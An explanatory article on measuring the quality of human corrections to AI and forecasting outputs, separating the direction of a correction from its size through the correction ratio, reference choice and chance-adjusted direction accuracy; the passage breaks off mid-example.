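# Scoring human corrections to model outputs by direction and magnitude separately

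## How human corrections reach a model

People often train and check AI systems by correcting a model's outputs, and every correction has a direction and a size. Suppose a language model grades an essay 5 out of 10. A teacher raises the grade to 7, and a panel of examiners later agrees that the right grade was 8. The teacher moved the grade in the right direction, but by two points instead of three.

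The baseline output is what the model produced before a person changed it, here 5. The reference is the outcome or agreed answer used to judge the correction, here 8. The needed change is the reference minus the baseline output (+3), and the correction is the person's version, here the teacher's 7, minus the baseline output (+2). The two have the same sign, so the direction was right. The correction ratio is the correction divided by the needed change, here two thirds, so the teacher's 7 is an undershoot. A 9 would have been an overshoot, and a 4 would have been a wrong-way correction, which moves the output away from the reference.

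Researchers who study how people adjust computer-generated sales forecasts have scored corrections on both direction and magnitude for years. Doing the same for the feedback that trains AI systems has been proposed but is not common practice, and it is difficult because most of that feedback is not numerical.

### What each form of feedback records

*JudgmentBench* (2026) lists two dominant forms of training feedback for answers that can't be checked mechanically: choices between pairs of responses, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. Several other forms exist. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats each form as a choice from a set of options, which helps show how much information it can convey. Someone rating a response picks a number from a range, while someone comparing two responses has only two options, so the comparison records only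 the direction of the preference.

| Form of feedback | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or rating | Yes | Yes |
| Rewritten text | Assumed | Only as the amount of text changed |
| Choice between two responses | Yes | No |
| Choice with a stated strength | Yes | Yes, on the rater's own use of the scale |

Corrections that change a number or rating are the easiest to score. *SenseAI* (2026), a dataset of expert corrections to a model's sentiment labels for financial text, sorts the changes by severity. Experts corrected 51.4% of the labels. Light corrections made up 49.7% of all observations and there were no complete reversals, so the model was mostly right about direction and off in magnitude. But the sorting treats the expert's label as correct, so if an expert moved a good label in the wrong direction, that would count as another model error.

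Rewritten text is harder to interpret. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit, such as a change to a drafted email, yields three training signals. The edited text is a target to imitate. The edited text and the model's draft also form a preference pair, in which the edited text counts as the better response. Finally, the edit distance, roughly the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions, measures how much the user had to change. Edit distance captures the size of a change but not its direction, so deleting a false sentence and deleting a true one of the same length give the same score.

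The direction comes from the assumption that people edit things to make them better. In a weaker version of this assumption, users may turn a good response into a bad one, but they make the reverse change more often. The ratio between the two rates equals the ratio of the good response's probability to the bad one's under the ideal model. Misra and colleagues, who propose this version, also allow for undershoot, where a user repairs only part of a response. The edited text is then a poor target for imitation but still the better half of a pair.

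Evidence from paid annotators for this assumption is mixed. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA for which one group of annotators wrote feedback on model responses and another group rewrote the responses to match. The main set has 14,461 rewritten responses. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same responses added about 33. The researchers suspect that editors cut text because deleting is less work than writing. They paired the bad edits with good ones so that training could penalise the bad ones.

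Professionals who edit model outputs for their own purposes may add information that the model did not have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient encounters in which a commercial AI tool had drafted the clinical note and a clinician had edited it. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. These changes may have been correct, since a doctor who has just seen the patient knows things the tool does not, but a model trained to reproduce them learns to make up such details. In tests on partly synthetic hospital summaries, fine-tuning on the raw edits brought the model's drafts closer to clinicians' own summaries on several measures but also increased unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits and those reflecting personal taste kept much of the improvement and largely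 avoided the increase in unsupported content.

Edits can still be a good source of direction. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) compared training on ordinary choices between two responses with training on pairs built by revising passages that annotators had marked as disliked. Training on the revision pairs produced the better model, even when each pair differed in only one passage. This may be because such a pair leaves little doubt about which difference the person cared about.

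Choosing between responses is still the main form of correction. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and Google (2026), in a summary of Gemini's training data, includes human-preference data in the later stages of training. Customers who tune Gemini supply a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Such a record, called a preference label, gives a direction relative to the other response, not to a right answer. If both responses are wrong, the label favours the less wrong one.

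Some datasets record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The sign is the direction and the absolute value is the size. The sizes differed between vendors. Overall scores from one vendor's annotators clustered near −2 and +2, while those from another's, who worked on the multilingual tasks, clustered near zero. The researchers could not tell whether the vendors had trained their annotators differently or the multilingual prompts were easier.

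Developers who record how strongly raters prefer an output do not always use that information. Anthropic's early work collected ratings on an eight-point scale but, Lambert notes, reduced them to a binary signal for training. No algorithm can fully recover the lost information, since *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only raters' choices, without their strength, can always select the best available model.

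### From preference labels to a reward model

The usual route from labels to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its central part is a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to give each response a numerical score. In outline, following the same textbook's chapter on reward models in the RLHF Book:

1. A language model, ideally the one in training or a close relative, writes two responses to a prompt. A person picks one. The record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.
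2. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number.
3. They run both responses of each pair through this model and adjust it so that the chosen response tends to score higher than the rejected one.
4. They let the original model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable.

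In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters and scores responses that no rater has seen. Any errors it learned in step 3 become part of the training goal.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It turns the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, into the probability that a person prefers one of them. With *g* for the score of response A minus the score of response B:

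P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since e to the power −1.5 is about 0.22, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 82%. A gap of zero gives 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

Training then minimises a loss, which for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and about 1.70 if the rater picked B. If the rater picked B, training also adjusts the two scores much more strongly, pulling them towards each other.

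The labels don't record the size of a preference, so the size of the reward gap comes from how consistently raters choose the same output. If 82 of 100 raters choose A over B, the gap that fits best is 1.5, and if 99 do, it is about 4.6. This measures how reliably people pick A, which need not match how much better they think A is. Nearly everyone would choose a paragraph without a typing error over the same paragraph with one, but would call the difference slight. Few pairs get a hundred raters, however, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF has to get preference strength entirely from how the reward model generalises across different comparisons.

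In step 4, the sign of the reward gap determines which response training promotes, and its size determines how much. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal end point has a known form, which Misra and colleagues restate with edit cost in place of reward. At that point, the odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by e raised to the reward gap divided by the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, a gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5, a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20, and a gap of −1.5 cuts them to less than a quarter. Training therefore promotes the wrong response if the gap's sign is wrong, and promotes the right one too much or too little if only its size is wrong.

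Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It applies the same loss to the language model itself, scoring each response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training.

### Why a single error figure is not enough

The model graded a second essay 5 when it deserved a 6. One reviewer changed the grade to 8 and another changed it to 4. Both are off by two points, so any average of absolute or squared errors treats them alike. But the first reviewer was right to raise the grade but raised it too far, while the second lowered a grade that was already too low. If these errors are habitual, they should be handled differently. Cutting the first reviewer's changes to a third of their size would give exactly the right grade here. Shrinking the second reviewer's changes can only move the grade back toward the model's 5.

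Even a signed error does not show whether a correction went in the right direction, because it leaves out the model's starting value. The reviewer who wrote 8 had an error of +2, so the correct value was 6. The model started at 5, so the reviewer moved in the right direction but overshot. Had the model started at 7, the same 8 would have been a correction in the wrong direction, still with an error of +2.

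Measures of agreement between raters can also fail to separate direction from magnitude. Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference on quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between two ratings. They chose it so that a clash between −3 and +3 would count far more than one between −1 and +1. But it penalizes ratings of −1 and +1 as much as ratings of +1 and +3, even though only the first two raters disagree about which response is better. The score is also higher because the researchers filtered the ratings first. They kept the three most similar ratings for each pair of responses and dropped the pair if those ratings spread over more than two points, a rule that still allows both −1 and +1.

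Agreement is also limited because it involves no comparison with a reference. Three teachers who all grade too generously will still agree closely with one another.

Researchers have begun to measure reward models' errors in direction and magnitude separately. Kaufmann and colleagues built artificial data with known true values, then flipped the signs of some differences and shuffled the sizes of others. Calibration error, the usual measure of how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Their replacement correlates only the absolute sizes of the true and predicted differences, so it stayed at its best value when only the signs were wrong. They intend it to be used alongside ordinary accuracy, which measures direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also counts a reward model's wrong rankings separately from measuring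 how large the mistaken gaps are.

These measures evaluate reward models, not the people whose judgments went into them. It is unclear whether the quality of human feedback can be judged by direction and size separately, since little of it records both. It is also unclear whether errors in direction or in size contribute more to reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward model scores highly and what people want. Corrections in the wrong direction favour what people did not want, but a person may make them only occasionally, while a habit of overshooting can affect every correction that person makes.

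## Choosing the baseline and the reference answer

Before scoring a correction, an evaluator must settle which output the person saw, what quantity the person was estimating, and which answer counts as right. A mistake about any of these changes the score even though the correction stays the same.

The baseline should be a saved copy of the exact output the person saw. Language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so running the model again may not reproduce it. In the essay example, the model gave 5, the teacher gave 7 and the examiners settled on 8, so the teacher undershot. If the log instead held a later run in which the model gave 9, the teacher would appear to have overshot, cutting the score by two points when one was enough.

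Some feedback methods leave no correction to score. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of giving written feedback on a model's descriptions of short video clips: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. A "no" or a marked word shows that something is wrong but not what should replace it. Only replacements and free text give a scorer a new version to compare with the old one. Training on these two kinds of feedback also produced the most accurate models, though yes/no answers did well for much less effort.

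### When people estimate something else

A person can adjust a forecast sensibly and still score badly if the scorer has a different quantity in mind. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied how staff at four British-based companies adjusted computer-generated demand forecasts. One was a national retailer whose four forecasters had to make more than 26,000 forecasts each week and adjusted about 8% of them. Their upward adjustments scored badly, raising the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. At the other three companies, adjustments improved accuracy slightly on average.

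The retailer's forecasters often entered a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, rather than an estimate of likely sales, so that the shops would hold enough stock. They might change a forecast of 500 units to 550, for example. If 510 units then sold, the needed change was +10 and the correction was +50, a correction ratio of 5. If 490 sold, the needed change was −10, so the same correction counts as wrong-way. A stock level of 550 would have been enough in both cases.

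This explains the 83% but does not show that the adjustments were good. The forecasters had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, so there was no agreed stock level to score them against. They also called their figures "forecasts", which could lead other managers to read 550 as expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend estimating the most likely demand before adjusting for the costs of having too much or too little stock. If staff record both numbers, each can have its own reference. The reference for the stock level takes longer to build because a level meant to be enough in 95% of weeks should still run out in about one week in twenty, so a single week can't show whether it was right.

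Recording the reason for each adjustment would have exposed the misunderstanding sooner. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

People may not estimate the quantity they are told to estimate, even when the instructions are clear. *A hidden anchor* (Fahimnia, Arvan and colleagues, 2023) found that both students and practitioners let the service level, the target probability that stock will cover demand, affect their demand forecasts, despite clear instructions to predict the most likely demand and a financial incentive to be accurate.

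A follow-up experiment by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, shows the size of the effect. It had 368 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. Each saw 30 weeks of sales and forecast the next week, four times over, twice for ordinary weeks and twice for weeks with a sales promotion. Written and spoken instructions told them that other departments would deal with stock, and they earned up to $10 for accuracy on top of a $5 fee. For a product with a long shelf life, average forecasts came out as follows, compared with a benchmark based on past sales:

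| Service level shown | Ordinary weeks | Promotion weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% |

The 98.5% target produced clear over-forecasting. The 85% target, which people in the industry regard as low, had no statistically significant effect. Participants with one to five years in the industry were more biased than those with no experience, so people may learn this bias at work.

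These participants forecast from sales histories instead of correcting a model's forecast, but the same thing could easily happen with corrections. Someone asked to rate only the accuracy of a chatbot's answer may mark it down for being rude. The simplest precaution is not to show irrelevant targets. Where that is impossible, as with the tone of an answer, a separate rating at least lets people record their objection elsewhere.

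### Where a reference can come from

| Source | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Waiting | Chance affects the outcome, and most text has none |
| Planted error | Designing realistic cases | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Expert panel | Specialists' time | Experts disagree or share a bias |
| Repeated labels | Several raters for every item | Most raters make the same mistake |

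A later outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it does depend on luck. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a forecaster who raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and then sees sales of 580, which makes the adjustment wrong-way. If such weeks average 620 and bad weather kept people at home, raising the forecast was the right decision, but it would still be scored as wrong-way. This happens most often when the needed change is small, because a little bad luck can reverse its sign.

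Fahimnia and colleagues generated the sales histories for their experiment with 368 participants, so they could reduce the effect of luck by using average past sales, plus the average effect of a promotion, as the benchmark. Companies don't know the process behind their sales, so they have to average over many outcomes instead. Recorded sales can also understate demand. If a shop stocks 550 units and sells them all, it can't tell whether demand was 551 or 700.

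When there is no outcome to wait for, the cheapest substitute is often the majority answer from several people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Better-qualified raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Paid online participants then checked the sentences with their own web searches. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6%. Participants completed about 25 ratings an hour, so each majority label took roughly 13 minutes of paid work.

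That is a small gain for the money. If raters made mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many sentences misled most of the people who checked them, and adding more raters of the same kind does little to correct those shared errors.

The majority vote was also less accurate than the researchers' AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. Using the vote as the reference answer would therefore have counted many of the fact-checker's correct verdicts as errors. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. It may make sense to collect repeated labels for cases like these and use a more accurate reference elsewhere.

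Experts cost more and still disagree with each other. Alne, Herstad and Reiling (2024) found significant variation in the grades that teachers gave to identical assignments in *Fairness in Grading*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments. One teacher's grade is therefore a weak reference for another's. A panel averages out personal quirks but not a leniency that all its members share. Panel members should answer without seeing the baseline output or the correction under review, since either could bias their answer towards it.

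### Planted errors and the Greek grading experiment

With a planted error, the researcher chooses the right answer first and then shows people a wrong one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject with a grade of 5 out of 10, beside a list marking each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

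The main outcome was the absolute gap between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), in a regression that adjusted for teachers' characteristics, subject and county. Without adjustment, the average gap was 1.38 points under the human label and 1.58 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%.

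When the grade of 5 was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 for the human label and 1.81 for the AI label, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an increase as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a model that combined both scenarios found that the label's effect differed between them. With either label, teachers ended up further from the fair grade after a lenient error than after a harsh one.

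Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI grade stand because they saw the AI as competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so the researchers call this evidence suggestive. Teachers also rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

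The absolute gap alone doesn't show what the teachers did wrong, but in this design it comes close. The model's grade was always 5 and the scale ran from 0 to 10, so when 8 was the fair grade, whole-number grades sort like this:

| Teacher's grade | Gap | Correction ratio (β) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 | Below 0 | Wrong-way |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | Uncorrected |
| 6 or 7 | 2 or 1 | 0.33 or 0.67 | Undershoot |
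| 8 | 0 | 1 | Exact |
| 9 or 10 | 1 or 2 | 1.33 or 1.67 | Overshoot |

If the gap is exactly 3, the teacher must have left the 5 alone, and if it is larger, the teacher must have corrected it in the wrong direction. Gaps of 1 and 2 are ambiguous, since a 7 and a 9 are equally far from 8. The lenient scenario works the same way in reverse, with 2 as the fair grade.

The published averages can't be split into direction and magnitude. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers left the AI's 5 alone and half gave the right grade, 8. It could also mean that half gave a 6 and half gave a 7, so that every teacher partly corrected the error. The researchers write that teachers let a harsh AI grade stand more often, but the averages would look the same if teachers had instead raised it by less.

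The researchers repeated the analysis with signed gaps, and again without grades that went past the fair grade, and got similar results both times. Overshoots therefore don't explain the effect of the AI label, and that leaves some mixture of uncorrected grades, undershoots and wrong-way corrections as the explanation. The individual grades are available on openICPSR, a public data archive, so anyone can count how many of each there were.

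In the experiment's registered plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to measure a different outcome, how close teachers' grades were to the first grader's. This distance from the baseline has its own limitation, which is that it doesn't show direction. A teacher who lowers the harsh 5 to 4 and one who raises it to 6 are both one point away.

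Planted errors work best when the right answer is beyond dispute, which tends to make the task artificial. The list of correct and incorrect parts made the fair grade easy to work out, so the experiment measured whether teachers would override a grade they could see was wrong. It is weaker evidence of whether they would notice a wrong grade in an ordinary pile of essays. Even here, the fair grade is 8 only if all five parts deserve equal weight. The researchers checked this by moving the fair grade up or down by a point, which did not change their conclusions. Each teacher graded only one exercise, which is enough to compare groups, but measuring an individual teacher's direction accuracy would take many planted errors per person.

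### Scoring a rewrite by how much better it is

A rewritten text has no single number to compare with a reference, so researchers often use edit distance instead, which measures how much the text changed but not how much it improved. Measuring how closely the rewrite matches a correct version does not solve this problem.

In an example from *Excision Score* (2025), a user asks a model to replace "anim" with "bar", and the model instead replaces "veniam" with "foo". The edit is wrong, but common similarity measures score it close to their maximum because nearly all of the text still matches the correct version.

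Edit distance also ignores the importance of a change. *MindCopilot* (2026) points out that character-level distance gives the same weight to correcting a factual name as to a trivial change of letters, and proposes a measure that gives factual corrections more weight. This measure better estimates the editor's effort, but it doesn't show whether the edit improved the output, because replacing a right name with a wrong one can take just as much effort.

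Comparing edit distances to a third text can give a rough direction. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a collection of contributions to public consultations, a language model rewrote citizens' arguments to make them clearer, and annotators corrected the rewrites. On average, the corrected versions were shorter than the model's and closer to the citizens' original words. The annotators seem mostly to have removed unnecessary content. The distances show that the corrections moved the text back towards the original, but not whether they made it clearer.

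*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) recorded people revising AI-assisted abstracts for scientific papers. They made about 300 edits per abstract, and the final quality did not improve. The weakest passages did improve, especially where editors replaced text instead of adding or deleting it. But replacing passages with text of average quality would also improve the worst ones, while making the best ones worse, so gains in weak passages alone don't show skill.

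The alternative is for raters who did not write the edit to score both the baseline output and the rewrite on each criterion, in random order and without knowing which is which. The quality gain is the rewrite's score minus the baseline's. On any criterion where more is better, a positive gain means the edit went in the right direction. Scoring magnitude as well requires a reference level, such as the score the same raters give to a version agreed by experts.

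Take a made-up example, a reply to a customer's complaint, with every criterion on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Criterion | Baseline | Rewrite | Reference | Needed change | Correction | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 6 | 7 | +3 | +2 | 0.67 |
| Brevity | 5 | 4 | 6 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Formality | 6 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The editor improved accuracy, but not enough, lengthened a reply that should have been shortened, and made its stiff tone too casual. The average gain across the three criteria is −1, which describes none of these errors. The average is also meaningless because the reply needed a lower formality score.

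If the model's draft already has the maximum quality score, such as 7 for fluency, an edit can only lower that score or leave it unchanged. Raters may also disagree. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people rated 200 edits on four criteria, including fluency and whether the meaning stayed the same. Their agreement was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Those were a model's edits to people's arguments, but human edits to model text are unlikely to be much easier to rate. With agreement this low, a half-point gain from a few raters is weak evidence that an edit helped.

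Automatic scoring would be cheaper. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models to judge writing quality and beat its comparison models by almost 10%, but still called assessing writing quality an open challenge. Automatic scoring also risks circularity if developers use one reward model to decide which human edits are good enough to train the next.

### When criteria conflict or raters disagree

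Some edits make a text better in one respect and worse in another. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied people editing a language model's text to match their own style. An automatic judge rated the edited text less linguistically acceptable, but the edits brought it closer to how each person normally wrote. In one case, two added lines raised the similarity to the writer's own text from 0.57 to 0.80. Many of these edits would count as wrong-way when scored for grammar but as improvements when scored for personal style.

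Which of them is right should depend on the task. These people were trying to sound like themselves, so style is the main criterion, and the loss of polish is a side effect to report separately. When several criteria matter, the scorer can choose weights before seeing the edits, or set a minimum, such as not counting an edit as an improvement if it makes the text less accurate. Weights chosen afterwards could make almost any edit score well. Similarly, when the clinicians added facts that their note-writing tool could not access, their edits may be right if the reference is the patient's condition and wrong if it is the information the tool had.

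Raters can also disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. Scoring against a single reference then penalises people for holding a legitimate view. The scorer can often still judge direction. Suppose the model grades an essay 5, and three examiners would give it 7, 8 and 9. They all think the grade should go up, so a teacher who raises it to 7 was right about direction. The size is less certain. The correction ratio is 1, 0.67 or 0.5 depending on the examiner, so the scorer should report that range. If one examiner would give 4 and another 7, the essay has no agreed direction. The scorer can leave it out of direction accuracy and report how many such cases there were, or score each person against the examiners who share their standard.

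### Adjusting for an imperfect reference

Even a good reference is sometimes wrong, which distorts measured direction accuracy in a predictable way. Suppose a person moves 80% of outputs in the right direction, and the reference independently points the wrong way 10% of the time. A correction is scored as right when the person and the reference are both right or both wrong. The first happens in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of cases and the second in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, so the person's measured direction accuracy is 74% rather than 80%.

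With *T* for the true direction accuracy, *q* for the share of cases in which the reference has the wrong direction, and *S* for the score that results:

S = T(1 − q) + (1 − T)q

Solving for *T* reverses the distortion:

T = (S − q) / (1 − 2q)

In the example, (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back 0.80. The formula covers only cases where the person's correction and the reference correction each go up or down, so outputs that needed no change, or that the person left alone, have to be handled separately.

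An imperfect reference also makes people look more alike than they are. Someone with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%, so the true ten-point gap between them and the first person shrinks to eight. The formula restores the gap but also magnifies random error. With 100 corrections and a score of 74%, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points before the adjustment and 5.5 after it. As *q* approaches 50%, the reference becomes no better than chance and the formula stops working.

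Researchers usually estimate the error rate *q* by checking a sample of cases against a more expensive reference. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues compared the majority vote with the better-qualified raters' labels and found it wrong for 19.4% of sentences. With a reference that unreliable, a true direction accuracy of 80% would appear as about 68%. The error rate may also vary between cases and is probably higher where the needed change is small, so it is safer to estimate it separately for small and large changes.

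The most doubtful assumption is that the person and the reference make their mistakes independently. If the same cases mislead both, they will agree on wrong answers and the person's score will be too high. Suppose again that the person is right 80% of the time and the reference 90%, but the reference is wrong only when the person is also wrong. They then agree 90% of the time, and the formula gives the person a score of 100%. The majority votes in the fact-checking study suggest that people share many mistakes, so raters from the same pool make a poor reference for one another. Planted errors avoid this problem because their answers don't come from raters.

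The formula also does not correct errors of size. Suppose a panel grades every essay one point too generously. Two essays deserve a 7, but the model gives one a 5 and the other a 9, and a teacher changes both grades to 7. Measured against the panel's grade of 8, the first correction has a ratio of 0.67 and the second a ratio of 2. The teacher was exactly right both times but appears to undershoot when raising grades and overshoot when lowering them. If many people show this same pattern, the error is more likely to be in the reference than in their corrections.

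## Calculating the direction and size scores

With a baseline output and a reference settled, an evaluator can score a correction by a single division. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, introduced the correction ratio to study how managers at a pharmaceutical company behaved after an adjustment had made a sales forecast much worse. With *F* for the correction and *R* for the needed change:

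β = F / R

Besides a correction's direction and size, the ratio shows whether it made the output more accurate. Before the correction, the output is *R* away from the reference. Afterwards it is *R* − *F* away. Dividing the second distance by the first gives the relative error:

|R − F| / |R| = |1 − β|

A correction helps only if this is below 1, so β must lie between 0 and 2. Every undershoot helps, and every wrong-way correction does harm. An overshoot helps only if it passes the reference by less than the baseline output fell short of it.

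Petropoulos and colleagues sort corrections into the nine groups below. The last column follows from the formula.

| β | Type of correction | Effect on accuracy | Error after ÷ error before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Extra-large overshoot | Big loss | Above 2 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Large overshoot | Loss | Above 1, up to 2 |
| 2 | Overshoot | None | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Overshoot | Gain | Between 0 and 1 |
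| 1 | Exact | Maximum gain | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Undershoot | Gain | Between 0 and 1 |
| 0 | No correction | None | 1 |
| From −1 to just below 0 | Wrong-way | Loss | Above 1, up to 2 |
| Below −1 | Large wrong-way | Big loss | Above 2 |

A "big loss" is a correction that more than doubles the error. The researchers chose that threshold themselves and note that other applications may need a different one. Their findings stayed practically the same when they set the threshold at 1.5 or 2.5 times the original error, but some changed when they counted every harmful correction as a big loss.

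In Fildes and Goodwin's example, a forecast was raised from 600 to 650, and sales were 580. The correction was +50 and the needed change was −20, so β is −2.5, a large correction in the wrong direction. The error grew from 20 units to 70, so the relative error is 3.5. If sales had been 620, the same correction would have had a β of +2.5. It would have been in the right direction but still harmful, though much less so, because the error would have grown only from 20 units to 30.

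### Where the ratio breaks down

If the baseline output was already right, *R* is 0 and β is undefined. Petropoulos and colleagues set β to 1 if the person leaves the output alone and to infinity, which counts as a big loss, if they change it. Under this rule, changing a correct forecast of 600 to 601 gets the same score as changing it to 900.

Sales forecasts are so rarely exactly right that this hardly matters for them. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined 6,882 monthly forecasts at a maker of household and personal care products and found that the statistical forecast was exactly right in only 47. Models that give grades or labels are exactly right far more often. In the SenseAI dataset of financial sentiment labels, experts left nearly half of the model's labels unchanged. It makes more sense to put these cases in a separate category and report how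 often the person changed an output that was already right.

A very small *R* also makes β unreliable. Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast from 600 to 610 and sales are 601. The β is 10, an extra-large overshoot, although the forecast is only nine units out. A forecaster who raises a forecast from 600 to 850 when sales are 700 has a β of only 2.5 but is 150 units out. Small changes in sales can also change β sharply. In the first case, β would be undefined if sales were 600 and −10 if they were 599.

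Such values can distort a mean. If a person makes nine exact corrections and then adds 31 where only 1 was needed, the median β is 1, but the mean is 4, which suggests that the person habitually overshoots by a wide margin.

Davydenko and Fildes describe the same problem for any score that divides by the baseline's error. Baseline errors close to zero produce a few enormous ratios, which make the mean unreliable. These ratios hardly affect the median, but neither do large errors that really happened. Corrections can even look harmful by the mean and helpful by the median. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, found that when staff at three manufacturers raised forecasts too far, the percentage error grew by 8 points on average, while the median change was an improvement of 1 point. Most of these overshoots did little harm and a minority did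 a lot. An evaluator should therefore report both the median β and the share of corrections in each category of the table, so that readers can see the harmful minority.

The ordinary mean of relative errors can also be misleading. If a person halves the error on one output and doubles it on another, the relative errors are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary mean is 1.25, which would indicate harm even though the two changes offset each other proportionally. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1. But a single exact correction has a relative error of 0, which makes the geometric mean of the whole set 0. Davydenko and Fildes avoid this by dividing each product's average error after adjustment by its average error before adjustment. They then take the geometric mean of those ratios, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. For human feedback, the ratios could be calculated for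 each type of task instead of each product.

β also doesn't show whether the person moved the output up or down. It is 2 for someone who adds 20 when 10 was needed, and 2 for someone who subtracts 20 when the output should have fallen by 10. People can have different habits in the two directions. On Davydenko and Fildes's recommended measure, downward adjustments reduced the average error by 29% and upward ones by 4%. The combined figure, 10%, describes neither.

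Separate results can also reveal a different kind of mistake. Suppose one essay needs two points more and another needs two points less, and a teacher's final grade is one point too high on both. The corrections are +3 and −1, so β is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their median is 1, the same as if both corrections were the right size. Separately, the scores show that the teacher overshoots when raising grades and undershoots when lowering them, as a generous marker would. Subtracting a point from each grade would fix both.

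### Direction accuracy and chance

Direction accuracy avoids the problem of small denominators because it uses only the signs of *F* and *R*. Fildes and colleagues calculate it by counting how often sales exceeded the statistical forecast after someone raised it, and how often they fell below it after someone lowered it. If *F* or *R* is 0, it has no sign, so those cases need a separate count.

A person can get a high direction score without skill. Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are too low and the rest are too high, and that a person raises a random 80% of them and lowers the rest. The person's correction and the reference correction will both be upward in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both be downward in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The direction accuracy is therefore 68%, even though the person's corrections are unrelated to what each output needed.

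In general, with *u* for the share of needed changes that are upward and *c* for the share of corrections that are upward, the accuracy expected by chance is:

P* = uc + (1 − u)(1 − c)

Suppose that a second person, with the same 80% shares, makes 100 corrections:
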